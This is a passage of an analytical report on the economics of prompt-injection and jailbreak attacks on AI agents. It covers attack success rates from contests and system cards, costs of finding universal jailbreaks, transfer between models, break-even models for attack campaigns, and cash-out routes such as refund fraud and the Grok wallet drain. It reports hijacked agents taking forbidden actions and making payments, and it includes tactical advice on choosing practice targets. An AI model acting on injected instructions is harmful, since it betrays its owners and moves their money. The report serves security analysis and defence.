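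These researchers all studied jailbreaks, and their results may not apply exactly to hijacked agents. Opus 4.5's figures, for instance, don't fit a Beta distribution well. One matched to the success rates at one and ten attempts predicts about 85 percent at a hundred, but the actual rate was 63 percent. The cruder model with two groups fits better, which suggests that in some scenarios no attack in the test could have succeeded.

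### What two competitions found

The attacks used on Opus 4.5 came from a public contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how almost 2,000 people spent a month attacking agents built on 22 leading models, for prizes totaling $171,800. The organizers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, an attacker had to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records.

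Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and some 62,000 succeeded, or one in 29. Every model broke its rules at least once in each category of misbehavior the organizers had chosen. Attackers succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions when they typed to the agent directly and in 27.1 percent when they hid instructions in material the agent read. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as unauthorized use of a tool, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2 percent of sessions and hidden instructions in 36.8 percent.

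Zou and colleagues then collected 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark that others can run on new models. Most of the 19 models they tested broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios after a single attack, and in nearly all scenarios after ten. These rates are far higher than one in 29 because the benchmark leaves out the failed attacks, which a real attacker also has to pay for.

The benchmark has about 107 attacks per scenario. If each attempt uses a different one, an attacker with a hundred attempts will have tried nearly all of them. This may be why the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 seemed to level off near 63 percent. New attacks might still succeed in the remaining scenarios.

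Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, give a better idea of how long people take to write a new one. Their contest simulated an email assistant. Participants sent it an email, and won if the assistant then sent a message of the attacker's choosing to an outside address. The first phase, which began in December 2024, drew about 371,000 submissions, and fewer than 1 percent succeeded completely:

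| Stage | Submissions remaining |
|---|---|
| Sent | 371,000 |
| Assistant retrieved the email | 362,000 |
| Defense did not detect the attack | 180,000 |
| Assistant tried to send a message | 7,200 |
| Message went to the right address | 6,100 |
| Message had the right content | 3,000 |

Only 4 percent of the undetected emails got the assistant to send anything, whereas 19 percent of the detected ones did, or would have if the defense had not stopped them. Participants who toned down an attack to get it past the defense often made it too weak to influence the assistant. An attacker who must both evade the defense and influence the assistant is therefore less likely to succeed than one would expect from testing either obstacle alone.

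Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted how many submissions each successful team made before its first success. The average depended on the defense:

- 89 against a text classifier, a program trained to recognize the wording of attacks;
- 159 against TaskTracker, which looks in the model's internal activity for signs that an email has drawn it away from the user's task;
- 506 against an LLM judge, a second language model that the researchers asked whether an email contained an attack.

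At a hundredth of a cent per email, 506 attempts cost five cents, so the defenses made attacks expensive mainly in people's time.

These averages leave out the teams that gave up. When the attacker had to extract a confidential figure from another email, 60 percent of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier on GPT-4o-mini succeeded, while 32 percent beat the judge and 17 percent beat all the defenses together. In a second phase with stronger defenses, no team beat the full combination on that model. The number of attempts needed also varied widely between teams. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the standard deviation of the number of failures would be about equal to the average. Against the text classifier it was 426, nearly five times the average. Most successful teams must have needed far fewer than the average of 89 attempts, while a few needed thousands.

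### Figures from developers

The models in both contests are now old, and some developers publish newer results when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes results from a benchmark of 1,130 indirect prompt injections in 28 scenarios. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other developers and government institutes, following a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) had run. These are the success rates within 15 attempts:

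| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than fifteen attempts against Opus 5.

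Comparing the models in this table is reasonable because they faced the same attacks. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards, so this difference probably doesn't favor Claude. Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because participants in the contest that supplied the attacks had worked on that model directly.

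The figures predate Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so they describe models slightly behind the best now in use. Anthropic called another of its models, Mythos 5.1, its most robust yet on this benchmark.

Comparing results from different system cards is riskier. Opus 4.5's 4.7 percent and Opus 5's 0.2 percent come from different benchmarks, because Anthropic dropped the older one after its models came close to a perfect score. A test can also change while keeping its name, as with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that Anthropic uses to test coding agents and that improves with practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 gives Shade a success rate of 10 percent within 200 attempts. In July 2026, Shade succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios, or 58 percent. Opus 4.8 may have been more vulnerable to these attacks, but Shade had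 also had more practice.

The same model can also be much easier to attack in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding test. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the chance of succeeding at least once was 17.8 percent with one attempt and 78.6 percent with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 percent.

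Opus 5's results against attackers who could adapt show how unevenly the weaknesses are spread. The last column gives the share of scenarios the simple formula predicts from the success rate per attempt.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
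| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |

In the computer test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Agents used in situations like that one are at serious risk, but agents in situations like the other 13 may not be at risk at all, so the average success rate of 0.54 percent doesn't describe the risk to either group.

These results are for the model without extra safeguards. When Anthropic added a program that checks incoming material for injected instructions, the number of coding scenarios that attackers broke fell from 13 to 4. In the browser test, Anthropic combined such checks with a second program that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack succeeded.

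### What a benchmark rate leaves out

A fixed list of attacks tends to make models look safer than they are, because developers can train against familiar attacks. On several earlier agent benchmarks, at most 0.2 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-5, but about 23 percent succeeded when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their email contest. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from under 5 percent to 32 percent. Participants had written the contest's attacks for other models, so attacks tailored to these two might have succeeded more often.

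On the 2026 benchmark, Mythos 5 was nearly as robust as Opus 5, with an attack success rate of 2.6 percent within 15 attempts. But in Anthropic's browser test, which used attacks by professional testers, attacks on Mythos 5 without extra safeguards succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios within ten attempts. In August 2026, a commissioned evaluation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported an attack success rate of 0.00 percent, while a researcher reported 60 to 80 percent on a small sample.

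Tests with adaptive attackers can instead overstate an attacker's chance of success. Anthropic lets its attackers practice on the same scenarios it will score them on and gives them many tries at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target is set up, and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. The email contest also favored attackers, who knew which defense they were up against, learned after each submission which steps had worked, and faced no penalty for failing. Someone who types to a customer-service agent gets at least some of this feedback, but someone who plants text on a web page might never find out which of 506 versions came closest to working.

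An attacker who can't get feedback from the target can get it by practicing on a copy of the agent. This is easy if the target is a widely sold product, and harder if a company has built its own agent with private instructions and tools. The success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore a better guide to attacks that strangers send blindly, while the rate for adaptive attacks is a better guide to attacks on agents that anyone can buy and study.

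A test in which no attack succeeds may not rule out profitable attacks, because cheap attacks can be profitable at success rates too low for most tests to detect. If an agent withstands attacks in all of 129 representative scenarios, the true share of scenarios in which it is vulnerable could still be as high as 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If a message costs a hundredth of a cent and a success brings in $100, the attacker breaks even at a success rate of one in a million. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below that, a tester would need about three million independent attempts without a success.

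## The cost of finding an attack and how widely it can be reused

Finding a message that works can cost an attacker far more than the hundredth of a cent it costs to send. The attacker pays this discovery cost, F, once, and can then use the message on every agent it fools until someone blocks it. If F is $2,000, it adds $200 to the cost of each attack over ten uses, and two cents over 100,000 uses.

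Writing the text is the cheap part of finding an attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that using a language model to generate variants of forty existing injections cost about two cents. But an attacker still has to try the variants on an agent to learn which work.

### The price of getting past a model's safeguards

The most detailed figures on the cost of finding an attack come from a related problem, users trying to misuse chatbots. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group FAR.AI, measured what it costs to make a model help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The researchers looked for *universal jailbreaks*, which they define as ways of presenting a request that get usable answers to at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in one of these fields.

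The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that an experienced tester had put together.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
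| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The $58 and $278 are averages, the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so the team also modeled a thrifty attacker who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first reliable one. The cost is then roughly

**price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates**

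The thrifty attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Candidates that pass get 103 tests in all, enough to distinguish a reliable jailbreak from one that passed by chance. The correction raises the cost when most working candidates are variations on one trick, because a random search then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a query costs five cents, one candidate in 20 passes the first test, and one in 100 of all candidates is reliable. The attacker makes about 13 queries per candidate and spends about $64 before finding a jailbreak, or $96 with a correction factor of 1.5. Giving every candidate the full 103 tests would raise the $96 to about $770.

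With the measured values, the thrifty attacker's cost was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the field. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. For Fable 5 and Sol, the team could give only a lower bound. They are 95 percent confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, this attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 per field to find it.

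All these prices cover model fees, but not working time or the cost of acquiring FAR.AI's testing software. Skill also makes a large difference. The expert's combinations worked on Grok 77 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for random ones. The study excluded methods that adjust an attack according to the target's replies, which cost more to run but can be especially effective against strong safeguards. The $14,200 is therefore a minimum for random search through a fixed list, and a skilled attacker using another method might need less.

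These results don't measure the cost of hijacking an agent, because the team typed requests directly to the models, making the user the attacker. A model can resist one kind of attack better than the other. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 combinations here, but on the injection benchmark described earlier, attackers hijacked it in 20 percent of scenarios within 15 attempts.

### What automated attacks on agents cost

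Researchers have measured the money or computing time needed for several automated attacks on agents, in which one language model writes injections and revises them based on the target's responses. In *SecPO*, a successful attack cost an average of $2.68 against Gemini 3.1 Pro and $8.64 against GPT-5.5, compared with the $34.90 given earlier for the hardened model. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that keeps notes on what has worked, for about $20 in fees for the target models and $115 for the attacking model. They estimate that training an attacker by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, can cost more than $100 in target fees alone. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared four automated attackers and found that each attempt took between 0.6 and 14.5 seconds on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, including any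 training.

These are small sums, but they mostly pay for hijacking one simulated agent doing one task. An attack that works widely may take many such successes to find. Spending more also helps little against a strong target. When Damianakis and Psounis tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a standard injection included in the benchmark succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios on the first try. Their own attacker, with more than 500 attempts per scenario, raised that to 6 of 97.

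Wang and colleagues built an attacker that comes closer to a reusable discovery. It reused its notes against models it had not encountered before. With at most ten attempts per scenario, it hijacked GPT-5.1 in 62 percent of test scenarios, but Claude Opus 4.5 in only 5 percent.

### How far attacks carried over in the 2026 contest

Much of the evidence on reuse comes from a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues organized with several AI developers and government institutes and reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The attacker controlled one item the agent would read, such as an email, code file or web page. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios,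 leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

About 8,600 attempts succeeded, or one in 31. That comes to less than $5 of prize money per success, not counting the participants' unpaid hours. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and Opus in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email or shopping systems (4.8 percent), followed by agents operating a computer through its screen (3.1 percent) and coding agents (2.5 percent).

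Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so success was no harder to achieve at the end of the contest than at the start. This may be partly because participants reused tricks that had already worked.

Real attackers would usually do worse than the participants, because participants could read the conversation before writing their injection, they knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organizers had asked for the providers' extra filters to be off. The models tested also date from 2025.

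Afterward, the organizers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 2.5 percent of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53 percent of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open model. Success depended most on which model an attack had first worked on. The 44 attacks that had first worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had first worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and 1 percent of them worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

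An attacker who wants wide reach should therefore look for attacks on the strongest model they can practice on, even though finding each one takes longer. At the contest's success rates, one success took about 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 and 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But 44 attacks are a small sample, and participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

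A proven attack doesn't work every time. When the organizers reran successful attacks on the same models, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time.

Some attacks also carried over between tasks. Dziemian and colleagues found a family of 63 nearly identical texts, all written by one participant, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The next most widely reusable family worked in eight scenarios.

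### When a campaign recovers its discovery cost

How soon an attack pays for itself depends on how many agents it reaches each day, n:

**days to break even = F / [n(pmV − c)]**

Suppose finding the attack costs $2,000, or about 32 hours of work at the engineer's wage that Heiding and colleagues assumed. Suppose also that all the agents are identical, the attack works on half of those it reaches, and the attacker keeps $2 from each success. Each agent reached is then worth $1 on average. Sending costs are negligible at a hundredth of a cent per message, so the attacker breaks even after reaching about 2,000 agents.

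| Agents reached per day | Days to break even | Profit if blocked after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | −$1,950 | −$1,650 | −$500 |
| 200 | 10 | −$1,800 | −$600 | $4,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | −$1,000 | $5,000 | $28,000 |

The blocking times are assumptions, and they affect the result as much as F does. At 200 agents a day, blocking the attack after a week makes an otherwise profitable campaign lose money, even though the model is no harder to fool.

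The attacker's best pace depends on what prompts the provider to act. If the provider blocks the attack once it has reached 1,500 agents, the attacker loses $500 no matter how fast the attack spreads. If the provider takes three days after the first complaint to block it, the attacker should reach as many agents as possible in that time.

A low discovery cost makes small campaigns worthwhile. If an automated tool found the same attack for $200, the attacker would break even after reaching 200 agents, which would take the slowest campaign in the table four days.

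### Why identical agents help both sides

When agents are identical, an attacker can reuse one discovery many times, but the provider can also fix a weakness for every customer at once. In the example, an attacker who could reach 100,000 agents on the first day would make $98,000, even if the provider fixed the weakness on the second. If the agents were all different, the attacker would have to pay some of the discovery cost again for each one, but each owner would have to notice the attack and fix the weakness alone.

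Providers can also pay to find attacks before criminals do. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by having it compete against defending models. OpenAI then used it to harden GPT-5.6, so every company that builds an agent on that model benefits without paying for the search. Wang and colleagues report that training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of a leading model. Few criminals could afford that, but OpenAI can spread the cost over all its customers. The hardening was incomplete, as the results against Sol show.

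Defensive work can carry over between models, much as attacks do. *SecPO* hardened a small Llama model in 18 hours on 16 GPUs and saved the attacks generated in the process. It then trained a larger Qwen model on those attacks, which took seven hours on eight GPUs and required no new search. In tests with agents, an adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 81 percent of tasks against the original Qwen model and 9 percent against the hardened one.

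A provider can protect everyone at once only if it runs the model itself. People who have downloaded an open model have to install the safer version themselves, and an old attack stays profitable as long as enough of them still run the old version.

### Whether rewriting defeats recognition

To block a reused attack, a provider has to recognize it. The simplest way is to compute a short fingerprint of each text and compare it with the fingerprints of known attacks, but this catches only exact copies. A more flexible way is for a program to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Dziemian and colleagues used fingerprints to remove duplicates from their data, and the similarity method to find the family of 63.

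An attacker can have a language model reword the message for every target at almost no cost, which makes fingerprints useless and similarity matching less reliable. But the reworded message can still use the same strategy to get the agent to abandon its task. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their techniques instead of copying published ones, because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording of widely shared attacks. In their experience, the same mechanism still works in a new form. A strategy may therefore remain useful for much longer than any particular wording of it.

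In the worked example, suppose the attack reaches 200 agents a day and the provider blocks each wording after three days. The first wording brings in $600, leaving the attacker $1,400 short. If each new wording costs $20 to write and test and works equally well, the attacker is $340 ahead after four wordings. If the provider can recognize the strategy itself after three days, the campaign ends with the $1,400 loss. Assuming that every wording works equally well favors the attacker, since participants in the email contest often weakened their attacks when they changed them to avoid detection.

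He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, developed a way to compare attack strategies. A language model describes how each successful attack works, leaving out task details such as names and account numbers. Software reduces the descriptions to a set of basic strategies, and a second language model grades how fully these explain a new attack. The grade should be high for a reworded copy and low for an attack that uses a new strategy. The researchers built this for testing models before release, and using it in deployment would add several steps to the handling of each incoming message.

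### Why thousands of attacks may contain only a few ideas

He et al. suspected that large collections of attacks were full of repeats, so they wanted to compare strategies. They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against a small model on 560 tasks. They then retrained a separate copy of the model on each attacker's successful attacks and tested both copies on 40 other tasks, using three kinds of attack absent from both copies' training data.

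| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 560 tasks broken | 33% | 69% |
| Successful attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Test tasks broken after retraining, worst of three attacks | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defense. He and colleagues report the same pattern in three of four comparisons across two models and two training methods. But two of those three showed differences of only one and two tasks out of 40, and the fourth comparison went the other way by one task. The finding depends largely on the gap between 11 and 19, and some of that gap could be chance. The test was also unusually hard. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them when the model had no protection.

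There is better evidence that the attacks repeat one another. As the two collections grew, the share of unfamiliar attacks that their strategies could explain soon stopped rising. Both attackers had features meant to encourage variety, but these rewarded differences in wording, which don't require a new strategy. Damianakis and Psounis saw similar repetition in other automated attackers. The most successful one they tested broke about twice as many scenarios as their own broadest search, but more than 99 percent of its successful attacks shared one technique. It used 21 of the 34 techniques in their catalog, compared with 31 for their own search.

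An attacker with thousands of working messages may therefore have found only a few strategies, and a provider that learns to resist those strategies can stop most of the messages from working at once. The same may be true of injections on the public web, most of which come from a few templates. But a developer who retrains a model on thousands of messages that repeat the same strategies may fix only a few weaknesses, and an attacker who puts in the work to find a different strategy can still get in.

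He and colleagues tried to correct this by rewarding their own automated attacker for finding strategies it hadn't used before. After they retrained on the results, attacks on the models they tested succeeded on at most 10 percent of the 40 hard tasks, even when attackers revised their injections about 250 times per task. The small model from the earlier comparison also completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, up from 62 percent. The researchers had also changed the training method, so the greater variety of attacks may account for only part of the improvement.

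## Turning a compromised agent into money

An attacker who controls someone else's bank account or AI agent still has to get the money out and keep it. The cash-out share, m, measures how successfully attackers do this. In several kinds of online crime, cashing out has been the hardest step, and criminals have had far more access than they could turn into income.

### Why spam depended on a few banks

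A spam-advertised shop needs a domain name, a web server, a supplier and a bank that will accept card payments for it. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues asked which of these would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010, worked out who ran the sites, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

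| Resource | How concentrated it was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised names | Under $1 per name in bulk |
| Web server | One provider hosted just over 10% of them | $5 to $200 per thousand infected machines |
| Bank | Three banks took payment for over 95% of the goods | Days or weeks of checks, plus setup fees |

Levchenko and colleagues obtained payment details for 76 of their purchases, and just 13 banks had handled them all. Over the next four months many of the shops changed banks, but only one new bank appeared. The researchers suggested that Western card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks involved. A few test purchases would keep the issuers' list of banks up to date, and the issuers could add a bank faster than a shop could find a new one.

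Companies whose products the shops were copying soon began to make test purchases and report the merchant accounts to Visa and Mastercard, which could fine the banks. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 of the businesses behind such shops for two years. Nearly every reported account disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened the next time the researchers tried to buy from a business that had lost an account.

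| Next purchase | Software, no complaint (44 accounts) | Software, complaint (16) | Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
| Went through another bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| Failed, as did all later ones | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |

Complaints made pharmacies change banks but didn't make them close more often. The software sellers fared worse, because one manufacturer complained about all of them and went after every new account they opened. Sixteen accounts is a small sample, but posts on the sellers' own forums support the finding. One participant wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM is the trade's name for pirated software), and a week later the forum reported that all the programs selling software had closed.

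Moving to another bank was also expensive. Payment companies that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10 percent of revenue for up to 180 days, so they can be holding as much as 18 days' worth of a shop's revenue at once. A shop that loses its account can lose that money too, and McCoy and colleagues say the sum often exceeded $1 million.

### Stolen passwords and scarce mules

A thief with only a stolen bank password can make only transfers that the bank can reverse. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) traces this limit to an American consumer rule. If a customer promptly reports a transfer they didn't authorize, the bank has to refund everything above $50. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and untraceably, a dishonest customer could send their savings to a second account of their own, claim theft and collect the refund.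 Banks therefore keep the power to reverse transfers that need only a password, and ask for identification and a signature before an irreversible one.

To get around this, thieves recruit *money mules*, who receive the stolen money in their own accounts and forward it, often believing they have a real job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends a mule $9,000 from a victim's account. The mule keeps $900 and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the victim complains, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule and returns it to the victim, which leaves the mule owing $8,100.

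Mules are hard to find and quickly used up. Brian Krebs, a journalist who interviewed more than 150 of them, found that most handle a single transfer. Yet one botnet alone was collecting bank passwords at a rate of about 300,000 a year, and Cisco estimated that there might be 10,000 stolen credentials for every one that mules could use. Criminals therefore offered passwords for 5 percent of the account balance at most, and in one case offered access to $10 million for $500. (These are asking prices. Florêncio and Herley knew of no published account of a completed sale.)

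Phishers seem to choose targets by how easily they can get money out. In 2007, 40 percent of phishing sites imitated PayPal, and less than 1 percent imitated any of the four largest American investment firms, which together managed almost $5 trillion. Florêncio and Herley's *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) notes that Fidelity, one of the four, had no better login security than PayPal. But PayPal exists to let strangers pay each other, so money is much easier to get out of it.

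When the supply of money mules limits theft, m falls as the number of successes rises. A thief with enough mules for 100 transfers can pick richer accounts from 20,000 stolen ones than from 200, but otherwise earns little more. Halving the number of break-ins would therefore hardly reduce theft.

*On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports that Krebs disagreed in part, objecting that the main victims are small and mid-sized businesses, which the consumer rule doesn't protect. Florêncio and Herley limited their argument to consumers, but banks often reverse thefts from businesses too. In five cases that Krebs documented and the researchers cite, thieves took $5.0 million and banks blocked or recovered $4.0 million. If mules kept a tenth of the rest, m was about 0.18. Five cases that a journalist found worth reporting may not be typical.

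The argument about dishonest customers applies to agents too. If a payment company promised to refund anything a hijacked agent spent, an owner could write the message that hijacks the agent, let it pay an accomplice and claim the money back. The company could afford that promise only if it could reverse the payment or find out who wrote the message.

### What a hijacked agent can yield

*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al., 2015) describes online crime as a loose federation of specialists who sell one another services. An attacker who is good at hijacking agents can therefore sell the results to someone who is good at using them, though the attacker then gets only part of the value.

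The table lists the main things an attacker can get from a compromised agent. The last column is mostly inferred from older kinds of crime, because few measurements exist for agents.

| Yield | Who pays or benefits | Can the owner undo it? | What the attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Fraudsters, rivals, or the owner under blackmail | No, but some data goes out of date | Little for most files, a lot for a few |
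| Passwords and access keys | Specialists in emptying accounts | Yes, by changing them before anyone uses them | A few percent of the account's value, or less |
| Refunds and credits | The attacker, posing as a customer | Usually, until the attacker spends them | Most of a cash refund, less of a voucher |
| Purchases | The attacker or a reseller | Usually, until the goods ship | The resale price |
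| Bank transfers | The attacker, through a mule | Often | Perhaps a fifth |
| Cryptocurrency transfers | The attacker | Rarely, without the recipient's help | Most of it, less the cost of selling |
| Recommendations | The seller of the recommended product | Partly, if the buyer returns it | A commission or the profit on the sale |
| Computing time | Anyone who needs it | No, though the provider may waive the bill | A discounted price for the time, or nothing in a denial of wallet attack |

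The theft of private data is irreversible but can still have a low cash-out share. Nobody can take back a copied mailbox, but the thief has to find a buyer who believes that the contents are real and that the thief hasn't sold them to many others.

An attacker who gets shopping agents to favor a genuine product could earn a commission on each sale, as pharmacy spammers did. Each commission is small, but the attacker doesn't need a money mule to collect it. Buyers who are happy with the product also have no reason to demand a refund, so the attacker may never receive a complaint.

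### Talking a service agent into a refund

Refund fraud needs the least criminal organization, since the attacker is already a customer. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* tested how easily such customers get concessions they aren't entitled to. The study sent 100 scripted messages, spread across ten kinds of business, to each of five models. Two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored every model's first reply, including their own, from 0 to 5 by how fully it granted the attacker's request. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

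The type of business mattered more than the model. Airline support, at 56 percent, was far ahead of hotel front desks at 28 percent. Banks, car dealers and shopping hotlines were between 13 and 17 percent, while healthcare portals, housing services and second-hand marketplaces were at 6 percent or less. After adjusting for the business and the judge, the study put the success rates by model at:

- 26.5 percent for DeepSeek v3.2;
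- 22.5 percent for GPT-5;
- 14.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro;
- 8.5 percent for GPT-4o;
- 6.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.1.

Each business had about ten scripts, so the ranking could depend heavily on how the author wrote the airline scenario. Newer models have also replaced all five.

The larger gap is between a reply and a payment. The agents had no tools, so a "success" was a sentence agreeing to a refund or an upgrade, and no money moved. In a real business, if the agent can issue the refund itself, the customer may have the money within minutes. If an employee has to approve refunds and rejects nine out of ten improper ones, the agent is just as easy to fool, but m is at most 0.1.

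The company also usually has the customer's name, payment card and booking on record, so it knows whom to bill or ban. Repeated attempts to manipulate the agent are therefore riskier for a customer than for someone who plants text on a web page.

### Why $16,000 of orders isn't $16,000 of income

Trading agents can move much larger sums. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, one false news item triggered $16,000 of orders from an agent that had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. The false news items contained no instructions, so they weren't prompt injection in the strict sense, but they changed the agent's decision 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 14 percent for messages containing instructions. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and now old model, but the five strongest attacks still changed GPT-5's decisions 45 percent of the time.

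None of the $16,000 goes to the attacker. The agent buys shares at roughly the market price, which its owner then holds. To profit, the attacker must buy the same shares first and sell them once the agents' orders have pushed up the price. The researchers estimate that each agent's order would move the price enough to cost its owner $5 to $20, and that the attacker would make about $10 per agent. The attacker in their tests had neither money nor a brokerage account.

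If we take the $16,000 as V, m is about 0.06 percent. An attacker who wants $10,000 would have to mislead about 1,000 agents at nearly the same time and have enough capital in place beforehand to benefit. Regulators already treat this as market manipulation, and the attacker's trades would be on record.

The owners' gains and losses had little to do with the attacker's. In a two-month simulation with six stocks, agents that read false good news every day finished $1,309 ahead of undisturbed agents on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply. Agents that read false bad news finished $309 behind. So an attack can control all of a victim's trading without causing a loss the victim would notice or a gain the attacker could collect.

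### The Grok wallet

The best-documented loss from an agent that can make payments happened in May 2026. Bankrbot, a trading bot that executes commands posted on X, had set up a cryptocurrency wallet for Grok, xAI's chatbot. An X user got Grok to post a message that Bankrbot treated as a payment order, and Bankrbot sent the user 3 billion DRB tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker didn't need the wallet's private keys, as CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out, because Bankrbot accepted Grok's post as authorization to pay.

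According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon afterward. ThreatCluster, a news aggregator, reports that the price temporarily fell by 40 percent. If it fell steadily while the attacker was selling, the attacker lost about 20 percent of the tokens' starting value in converting them to spendable money, even though the transfer was irreversible.

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* cites Bankr as saying that about 80 percent of the funds had been returned and the other 20 percent was in dispute. If the attacker keeps the disputed funds, worth $30,000 to $40,000 at the original valuation, m is at most 0.2, about the same as for the thefts from business bank accounts.

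Nobody reversed the transfer, so the recovery depended on the attacker's willingness to return the money. ThreatCluster's report names a user account as the attacker's, which may have made keeping all the money seem risky. A thief who couldn't be identified would have had less reason to return any of it.

One case is weak evidence of the usual rate of recovery. This kind of case also tends to become public, because anyone can see a blockchain transfer and a post on X. A company whose service agent had paid out $150,000 in improper refunds could correct its accounts without telling anyone.

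### What caps, delays and reversals do to the attacker's share

For payments, the cash-out share is the product of three fractions:

**m = share that limits let through × share not reversed later × share left after middlemen and selling costs**

If a payment is irreversible, the attacker keeps all the money the compromised agent sends. A spending cap reduces the amount sent, and so does a delay during which the owner can cancel.

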